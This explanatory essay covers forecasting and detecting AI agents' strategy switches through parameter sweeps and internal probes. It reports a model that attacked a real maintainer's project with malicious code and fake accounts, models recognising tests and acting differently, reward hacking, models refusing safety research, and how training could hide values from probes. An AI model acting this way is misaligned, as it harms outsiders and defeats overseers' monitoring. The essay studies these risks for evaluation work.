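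A plan's value is generally a curve in the discount factor γ, because a reward two steps away is multiplied by γ², one three steps away by γ³, and so on. The values of two plans can therefore cross more than once. Suppose one plan gives a reward of 4 now and 10 in two steps, and another gives 13 in one step. They are worth 4 + 10γ² and 13γ, which are equal at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8. The second plan is better between those values and the first is better outside them. Anyone who checked only γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.9 would find the same choice at both and miss two switches.

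The detection probability q also has a nonlinear effect once months affect one another. If the agent permanently lost its job when caught, its chance of still being employed after t months of shortcuts would be (1 − q)ᵗ. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9 and a choice between only honest work and the full shortcut, the threshold would fall from 0.4 to about 0.06.

### Halving the range

Testers can rarely write down an agent's rewards and options in full, but they can run the agent and search for the threshold by bisection. They start with two settings at which the agent behaves differently, test the midpoint, and keep the half whose ends still differ in behaviour. For the original two-strategy agent, the tests would fall at 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.438, 0.406, 0.391 and 0.398, placing the threshold between 0.398 and 0.406. These seven tests narrow the range from 1 to 1/128, or about 0.008,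 which would take about 100 evenly spaced tests.

A softmax agent makes each step harder, because a single trial may show its less common choice. At temperature 0.5 and q = 0.5, it takes the shortcut 12% of the time, and the majority of three trials matches its more common choice 96% of the time. At q = 0.406, it takes the shortcut 47% of the time, and the tester needs about 700 trials to be right 95% of the time. If the agent's temperature were 0.05, the tester would need only seven trials at that q.

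Even with a 5% chance of error at each step, at least one of the seven steps goes wrong about 30% of the time. An error at the first step confines the rest of the search to the wrong half of the range, whereas an error at the last step barely changes the estimate. Fitting a curve to all the trials together is safer. For a softmax agent, this curve can be a straight line in log-odds.

Bisection also assumes that there is only one threshold. A tester who checked only whether the three-strategy agent works honestly would find the corner at 0.5 but miss the one at 0.333. In the example with the two payment plans, the search could not start, because the agent makes the same choice at both ends of the range. Testing a coarse grid of settings before the bisection helps, though it can miss a range narrower than the grid's spacing.

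Hysteresis causes a different error. Suppose a bisection search between 0 and 1 uses a single copy of a local optimiser to find the tilt at which it leaves the left-hand valley of the two-valley landscape. At 0.5 the copy moves to the right-hand valley. It is still there at 0.25, 0.125 and every later test, because it would go back only at −0.385. The search therefore closes in on 0, the bottom of its range. Starting a fresh copy in the left-hand valley for every test gives the correct answer, 0.385. This is easy with language models, because a tester can restore the same starting text as often as necessary.

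### Sweeps over ability, reward and difficulty

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran a parameter sweep over the ability of learning agents. They trained the agents on nine proxy rewards, which are stand-ins for what a designer wants, in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, a video game and insulin dosing. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some simulations they also tried longer training, finer control and more accurate observations. With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true objective, and for four of those five, the true score dropped suddenly at a particular network size.

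In one traffic simulation, the true objective included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway, which slowed the other vehicles a little. Larger networks stopped the car before it merged, so the many cars already on the motorway kept their speed, but the passenger in the stopped car was stuck.

The proxy was the same at every network size, so stopping always scored better on it. Presumably the smaller networks failed to find this strategy or couldn't carry it out. That makes the jump more like the colleague's trick with the inspection log than a slowly closing gap, and it fits Pan and colleagues' conclusion that extrapolating trends will not catch every such case. Each point in the sweep was also a separately trained network, so no single agent changed its strategy.

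Pan and colleagues then tested whether a program could detect bad policies by comparing an unknown agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They measured how often each detector gave a randomly chosen bad policy a higher score than a good one; guessing would give 50%. The detector that did best on the pandemic task scored 88% on that task but only 57% on one of the traffic tasks. Every detector they reported fell below 60% on at least one task.

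Xu changed the reward itself to test the theorems about sudden policy changes. The first model had 72 billion parameters and was trained on safety questions, questions about human values and general requests, with a separate program scoring the answers to each kind. A second model differed only in a slight change to the safety scorer, and a third only in the removal of about 200 training prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify. Both performed very differently from the first on safety and values tests unlike their training data.

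This shows how sensitive training can be, but three models are too few to locate a threshold or to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. Xu also notes that noise in training often makes repeated runs differ. With only one model at each setting, some of the difference may have come from noise rather than from the reward or the prompts.

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, mapped a boundary in more detail. Their language-model agents moved objects between rooms and containers in a simulated puzzle. They varied two control parameters, the number of things to track and the number of conditions each step depended on. They used four levels of each and ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from 2025, always succeeded with 5 things to track, succeeded less reliably with 10, and never succeeded with 20 or 40.

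A fairly smooth decline can look like a sudden drop on a grid that jumps from 10 to 20. Song and Cai therefore ran a finer scan, with the second parameter at its lowest level, and placed the threshold at about 14. The same procedure gave about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama 3 70B, so one model's threshold is evidently a poor guide to another's.

The main test used this puzzle partly because pilot runs showed success falling by at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring settings. The boundary is therefore sharp partly because of how the puzzle was chosen, although success also collapsed in two other simulations that had not passed the same screening.

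The collapse was also a failure of ability rather than a change of preference, as the agents lost track of where things were. In the puzzle, 78% of Claude Haiku 4.5's failed runs near the boundary, and 75% of GPT-4o mini's, had an inaccurate record of the puzzle's state before the first invalid action, with a median lead of two steps. An observer could use the inaccurate record as a short warning, but only with access to the true state, which the simulator recorded and a real workplace would not.

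### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

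During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They summarised the run up to just before the model submitted the code, so that the model could continue from the summary. They then edited the summary to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The control parameter was the number of edits, which they varied from 0 to 16 in steps of two. They ran the model 25 times at each setting, with a simulator in place of the internet.

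The attack rate did not fall. With all 16 edits in place, the model continued the attack in 25 out of 25 runs, which would be unlikely if its true rate were below about 89%. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked the model directly about the situation, with about four or more edits it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. A tester who relied on these answers would have put the threshold at about four edits, but the behaviour had no threshold in the range tested.

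They then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. So the summary could change the model's behaviour, even though varying the amount of evidence about the maintainer had not. A flat sweep rules out a threshold only in the parameter the testers varied, and only over the range they tried.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it complete its task. For example, it often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such files. If they are right, the edits changed the evidence without changing what the model acted on. In the inspection example, by contrast, two months without a visit change the agent's belief and its choice together.

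Other models also attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm a real person. This mismatch was clear in six of the seven models in the main comparison, but in only three when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the record from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

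### Settings nobody tried

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying incentives. It tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. The scenarios differed in the motivation for the research, the type of activity, how independently the model worked and whether it faced replacement. The study found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. If these models have a threshold for sabotage, it lies outside the combinations tested. None of the experiments described here varied the chance of getting caught, which triggers the switch in the inspection example.

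Two models can also get the same score for different reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But when Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's mostly cited practical obstacles. The researchers suggest that models held back by practical obstacles could misbehave more often where attacking is easier, so an easier attack might raise GPT-5.5's score and leave Opus 5.5's at zero. However, they did not vary the difficulty.

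Parameters can also interact. The two-strategy agent described earlier earns 6 for honest work. If only the detection probability falls, from 0.9 to 0.45, the shortcut is worth 5.5 and the agent stays honest. If only the wage falls, from 6 to 5, the shortcut is worth 1 and the agent still stays honest. If both fall, it takes the shortcut. Sweeping each parameter separately over these ranges would find no switch. Song and Cai saw an interaction in another of their simulations, in which agents had to find their way through rooms with locked doors. The number of things an agent could track depended on how many conditions applied to each move.

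Testing every combination of parameters soon requires too many model calls. Song and Cai studied six parameters, and four levels of each would give 4,096 combinations. At 100 runs per combination, up to 40 steps per run and three model calls per step, a full grid could take 49 million calls. They varied two parameters together and examined the other four separately, and even that was feasible only because their simulations were so simple.

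### When the agent recognises the test

All of this assumes that an agent behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Suppose the agent in the inspection example thinks there is a 20% chance that it is in a test, where someone would certainly notice a shortcut. If the tester sets the detection probability to q, the agent acts as if it were 0.2 + 0.8q. That falls below 0.4 only when q is below 0.25, so the tester finds a threshold of 0.25. In real use, where the agent doesn't suspect a test, it switches at 0.4. The tester would then declare a detection probability of 0.3 safe, even though the agent would take the shortcut at that level in real use. An agent that put the chance of a test at 40% or more would never take the shortcut during the sweep.

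Recognising the test may have affected the comparison between models. In only 2% of the simulated challenges, Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning that its conduct might be under test. Later Claude models raised the possibility much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from recognising the test.

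A model that thinks its target is imaginary may attack more freely than it would attack a real person. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack outside a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also called its target simulated when it attacked a real person.

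One remedy is to make the test hard for models to recognise. Souly and colleagues compared their simulated coding sessions with records of real use and found that none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish them. Testers would have to repeat that check for each new model. In the security challenges, 24% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs included a statement that its results were fabricated, compared with less than 10% for the older GPT-5.5 and 89% for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

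## Can the closing gap be read inside an AI model?

A parameter sweep infers an agent's preferences from its behaviour in tests, so it can mislead when the agent recognises a test. An observer who could read the agent's own estimates of each strategy's value could watch the gap between them shrink and work out when it will reach zero, without having to provoke a switch.

### Predicting the date

If the gap is 2 today and shrinks by 0.2 a week, a switch is due in 2/0.2 = 10 weeks. Exact readings from any two weeks would be enough to predict it.

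Now give each reading a typical error of 0.2, and let the observer have four of them, from this week and the three weeks before. The slope of the best-fitting line then has a typical error of

0.2/√(1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5²) = 0.09 a week,

where the numbers under the root are the readings' distances in weeks from the middle of the period. That is nearly half the slope itself. Even if the four readings happened to lie exactly on the true line, the observer could say with 95% confidence only that the switch was between 5 and 92 weeks away. The range is lopsided because the date depends on dividing by the slope, and a slope close to zero puts the switch very far off.

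More readings narrow the range quickly:

| Weekly readings | Typical error of the slope | 95% range for the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.089 | 4.6 to 92 weeks |
| 8 | 0.031 | 6.8 to 16 weeks |
| 12 | 0.017 | 7.8 to 13 weeks |

The observer needs to know which reading corresponds to a tie, but not what units the readings are in. If the instrument doubles every reading, the gap and the slope both double, so the forecast stays at ten weeks. If it adds 0.4 to every reading, the forecast puts the switch two weeks too late.

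All this assumes that the gap keeps closing at the same rate. A newly discovered option or a sudden change of belief would make the prediction wrong even if the gap were read perfectly.

### Agents that calculate values

A Q-learning agent estimates the value of each action, so an observer can find the gap by subtraction. This gap can mislead when a strategy takes many steps, because each action's value assumes the best possible behaviour afterwards. Suppose completing a long shortcut is worth 2 less than honest work, but the agent could abandon it after the first step and lose only 0.1. The first step is then worth only 0.1 less than honest work. If the true gap shrinks by 0.2 a week, the measured gap stays at 0.1 for nine and a half weeks and falls only in the last half-week. The observer needs the value of completing the shortcut, which the agent doesn't calculate.

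Small gaps are also unstable while an agent is learning. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a typical run of an agent learning to play Atari video games, a single training update changed the highest-valued action in about 10% of game situations. Over ten million updates, that comes to about a million changes in each situation. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the top action in about 5% of situations.

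These changes happen partly because training a network on a few examples also shifts its estimates for other situations. When two actions have nearly equal estimated values, a slight shift can reverse their order. A training method that widens the gaps between these values reduced the changes substantially, as did training only a linear part of the network. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that unintended changes in values and in behaviour reinforce each other.

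A near-tie in one snapshot of a learning agent is weak evidence that a lasting switch is close. Averaging the gap over many snapshots should help. The problem disappears once training stops, because a fixed network always gives the same values for the same input.

An error in the agent's own estimates is different from an error in reading them. If the agent wrongly values the shortcut at 6.5, it will take the shortcut, and an observer who calculated the true values would not predict this. The agent's estimates, including its mistakes, are therefore more useful for forecasting its choices than the true values are.

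An actor-critic agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, or value head, which estimates the reward the agent can expect from its present situation if it carries on as it is. The critic gives one estimate for the whole situation rather than one for each option. For the honest worker, that estimate would stay at 6 while the gap fell from 5 to 0 over fifty months. An observer could show the critic a situation in which the agent has already taken the shortcut, but its estimate there may be poor because it learnt from situations the agent actually met.

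### Estimates of success in language models

Many language models are trained without a critic. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) explains that a critic for a language model is a model of similar size, which roughly doubles the resources needed for training. A popular alternative compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt. Without a critic, an observer has no value estimate to look up and has to search for one in the language model's internal activity with a probe, a simple model trained to estimate a quantity from that activity.

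Choi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a model's average score on a prompt. They tested four models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, on mathematics, coding, tool use and following instructions. The probes predicted it about as well as separately trained critics, and often better, but they could also use the activity from one attempted answer, which the critics could not.

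This kind of information may occupy a small part of the network. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found that fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough to predict with moderate accuracy, before a model began answering, whether it would answer correctly. They then set 1% of the neurons to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75% to an average of 20% across four layers when they chose the neurons most useful for this prediction, but stayed at about 75% when they chose neurons at random. They describe this as preliminary evidence, partly because the predictive neurons may simply have unusually strong activity.

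In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) come closer to studying changes of strategy. They wrote conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. They took Qwen3-8B's average internal activity just after the text satisfied the rule and subtracted the average just before. The result is a direction in the model's activity, which they call the value axis. On rules not used to construct it, the axis gave text a higher score after the rule was satisfied than before more than 95% of the time.

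On competition mathematics problems, the reading along this axis dropped sharply just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. Pushing the activity towards low value caused more of these changes, and pushing it towards high value caused fewer. So the quantity seems to influence whether the model persists with an approach.

But the axis measures only how well the model's current course is going. When Jiang and colleagues raised the reading on one option in a list, the model did not choose that option more often. Like the critic, this reading could show that the current strategy is failing, but it would probably miss a switch made because the alternative has improved.

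### Preferences between options

An observer needs values for at least two options to measure the gap between them. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) inferred such values from a model's choices in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly offered the model two tasks and let it pick one to complete. They then assigned each task a numerical utility so that the differences between utilities best explained the choices. Under the softmax rule, for example, a model that picks one task over another 88% of the time values it two temperature units higher.

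Next, they trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the model's activity as it finished reading a task. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and measured utility was 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. On topics left out of the training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87, respectively.

This is impressive for a survey of preferences but rather imprecise for a near-tie. With a correlation of 0.87 and errors that follow a bell curve, if the probe places one task half a standard deviation above another, the measured order is reversed about 24% of the time. A constant error for a particular pair would not change the trend in the gap, but it would shift the predicted date of the switch.

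Such a forecast could be tested on an existing game. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) asked language models to maximise points, but attached a stated amount of pain or pleasure to certain choices. In four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the majority choice switched in at least one version of the game when the stated intensity passed a threshold.

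*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) measured the margin between Gemma-2-9B's scores for answering "2" and "3" as it played a similar game. This margin equals the log-odds between the two answers. Adding a pain–pleasure direction to the model's activations shifted the margin. However, the model almost always avoided the painful option, so it had no threshold to approach on the pain side. Repeating the measurement on a model that does have a threshold, while raising the stated pain in small steps, would show whether the margin closes steadily enough to predict the switch.

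### Reading the plan

Other probes read what an agent is going to do. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square on the board, their probes read whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and together these readings traced a route.

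They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the internal pattern for "never step here" to squares along the short route, and a pattern directing the agent down the long one. When they did this in the most responsive layer, the agent took the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% when they added random patterns of similar strength. So the plan the probes read helps determine what the agent does. But the probes don't show how close the agent came to choosing the other route.

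When a decision becomes readable inside a language model varies. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would use an external tool, such as a search engine. Given one case where the model went on to use a tool and one where it didn't, the probes ranked the first higher more than 90% of the time, before the model had written any reasoning. Altering the model's activity along the direction associated with the decision reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. Altering it along an unrelated direction reversed none.

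*Why2Speak* (2026) gives a counterexample. Three quarters of the way through a model's reasoning, a probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 on the same kind of measure, no better than a prediction from the text alone. The score jumped to 0.976 at the end of the reasoning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) falls between the two. Its probes identified which of four moves an agent would make next 41.5% of the time before the agent reasoned and 66.5% afterwards.

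Even the early readings give a warning time no longer than the model's reasoning. Like the brain recordings that preceded switches in people and rats, they can show that a change is under way, but they do not measure how much weaker inspections could become before the agent switched strategy.

A graded reading would be more useful for that. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes models trained on different mixtures of normal answers and answers that exploit a grader's flaws. The internal score for reward hacking rose with the share of exploitative answers, fairly steadily in two model families and with some levelling off in a third. But each mixture produced a separate model, so the trend does not show how the score would change in one model approaching a switch.

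### A score for conversations

In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (May 2026) try to forecast when a language model's answers will turn from desirable to undesirable. Their method uses no value estimates. It represents the conversation so far by C, a list of numbers obtained by averaging the model's internal activity over the text. B is the same average for six desirable sample phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and D is the average for six undesirable ones.

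The dot product of two such lists multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so it is large when the lists point strongly in the same direction. The score is

x = C·(D − B).

If x is positive, the conversation matches the undesirable phrases better, and the forecast is an immediate shift. If x is negative, the model should start with desirable sentences, and may shift after n of them, where

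n = C·(D − B) / (B·(B − D)) × exp(B·(C − B)).

The formula balances the influence of the prompt against that of the new sentences. A language model's attention mechanism weights each earlier piece of text by the exponential of its dot product with the current state. While the model is producing desirable sentences, that state is close to B, so the prompt has weight exp(B·C) and each new sentence has weight exp(B·B). Before weighting, the prompt contributes C·(D − B) to the score and each new sentence contributes B·(D − B). Setting the weighted total to zero and solving for the number of new sentences gives n.

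For example, let C = (2, −2), B = (1, 0) and D = (1.5, 1). Then x is −1 and the prompt's weight is 7.4, so the prompt contributes −7.4. Each desirable sentence contributes 0.5 × 2.7, or about 1.36, where 2.7 is its weight. The total reaches zero after 5.4 sentences. If C were (2, −0.9), x would be 0.1 and the formula would predict an immediate shift. Desirable sentences can cause the shift only if B·D is larger than B·B, as it is here. Otherwise each one moves the total further from zero, and the formula predicts no shift.

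Johnson and Huo tested seven small models, with 124 million to 12 billion parameters, on three questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The method correctly classified the shift as immediate or delayed in 19 of the 21 cases. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would be about 71% to 97%.

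The 21 tests are unlikely to be independent, because they repeat the same three questions across seven models, and those models come from only three families. If a question's wording largely determines the answer, the number of independent tests is closer to three than to 21.

The comparison with chance also depends on how often each outcome occurs. Johnson and Huo calculate that guessing would do this well about 1 time in 9,000, assuming a guess is right half the time. If 15 of the 21 shifts had been immediate, always predicting "immediate" would have been right 71% of the time, and the chance of getting at least 19 right at that rate is about 4%.

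Scoring each forecast only as "immediate" or "delayed" tests even less of the theory than the number of cases suggests. The forecast depends only on the sign of x, calculated after the model has produced its first token. A shift after one sentence and a shift after twenty count as the same result, so the 19 successes do not test the formula for n. Johnson and Huo also report 18 correct out of 19 after leaving out two cases close to the boundary. One of those two was therefore wrong, and a warning matters most in cases close to the boundary.

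Their other tests are broader but less direct. In a simulated network layer with random weights, the shift happened roughly one step later than the formula predicted. They also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had reported psychological harm. As they had predicted before the data were released, the share of undesirable content earlier in a conversation was the best predictor of an undesirable reply. But this analysis used message labels rather than the chatbot's internal activity. It also can't show how the score would perform among ordinary users, because every participant had reported harm.

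The sign of x could still be a useful warning that takes little compute. A larger test should use many unrelated questions, compare the score with the model's own next-word probabilities, and check whether the predicted number of sentences is correct. Even if x passed that test, it would still measure resemblance to two sets of phrases, and a model can move towards undesirable text without ranking a new strategy highest.

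### Does the agent use what the probe reads?

A probe can predict a choice without reading anything that affects it. If a model prefers mathematics problems, a probe that only recognises mathematics will predict its preferences well. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

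The post *models have linear representations of what tasks they like* proposes testing a probe by changing the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. The probe's scores should change only if it tracks preferences rather than subject matter. Gilg and colleagues did this by instructing Gemma to play an evil character. Before the instruction, their probe scored harmless tasks 4.5 points above harmful ones. Afterwards, it scored the harmful ones 1.2 points higher. A similar probe trained on a separate model that only encodes text still scored the harmless tasks higher.

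Still, the probe became much less accurate. Its correlation with the evil character's preferences was 0.24, compared with 0.87 for the normal assistant's. An observer who calibrated the probe on ordinary behaviour might therefore get poor readings just when the model's priorities were changing.

A stronger test is to change the estimate and see whether the choice changes. Gilg and colleagues added their preference direction to Gemma's activations on the text of one task and subtracted it from those on the other. As they varied the strength, Gemma's chance of choosing the first task went from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers edited the board position encoded in the network's activations,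 the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

These interventions show that a direction can influence behaviour, but not that the reading is accurate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the best direction for detecting a concept with the best one for changing it, and found they differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. A probe may therefore be reading the right thing even if an intervention fails, and it still needs to be calibrated if the intervention succeeds.

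A test of a value gap could be more exact. In the inspection example, adding 1 to the agent's estimate for the shortcut should move the switch from a detection probability of 0.4 to 0.5. If the agent still switched at 0.4, the probe would be measuring something correlated with the estimate, not the estimate itself. If it switched at 0.45, the probe's units would be off by a factor of two. None of the studies described here moved a threshold by a predicted amount.

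### Strategies without an estimate

A probe can't read the value of a strategy that the agent has never considered, such as the colleague's trick with the inspection log. This limitation also applies to learning agents. Deng and colleagues note that a model that rarely reward hacks at first may discover an exploit during training and then use it more and more.

Researchers can sometimes prompt a model to use a strategy it would otherwise rarely use. EleutherAI, a research organisation, trained a copy of a model on known exploits, had the copy write out its reasoning, and gave the original model the beginning of that reasoning to continue. This made exploits more likely, so the researchers could study them while they were still rare without such prompting. Early in training, though, the method underestimated the rate of exploits by orders of magnitude. It also needs examples of exploits, so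 it would not find one that nobody has thought of.

### Training against the reading

Training can also change what a reading means. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 versions of their model to pick a particular word from a list. That word had the highest reading on the value axis in 21% of trials before this training, about the rate expected by chance, and in 36% afterwards. When told to use the favoured word in variable names, the trained models also wrote fewer explanatory comments, as models did when the researchers raised the value reading directly. The word made the models act more confident without making their code more likely to work.

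The danger is greater if developers penalise a model whenever a probe shows a high value for the shortcut. Training could reduce the penalty by making the shortcut less attractive to the model, or by leading the model to encode the shortcut's value in a way the probe doesn't detect. The probe's reading would fall either way, so a fall would be as ambiguous as the drop in openly discussed shortcuts in Google's accidental training run.

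Developers can avoid this by using the probe only for monitoring. Choi and colleagues show that it can also be used in training, provided it doesn't affect what the model is rewarded for. They sample two answers to each prompt and judge each against a prediction based on the other, so distorting the probe's reading of an answer doesn't improve how that answer is judged. As the model changes, they refit the probe using the scores of recent answers.

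Refitting a probe for the value gap would be harder. An agent that has always worked honestly produces no scores for the shortcut, so the observer would have to get them from test situations, which the agent might recognise as tests.
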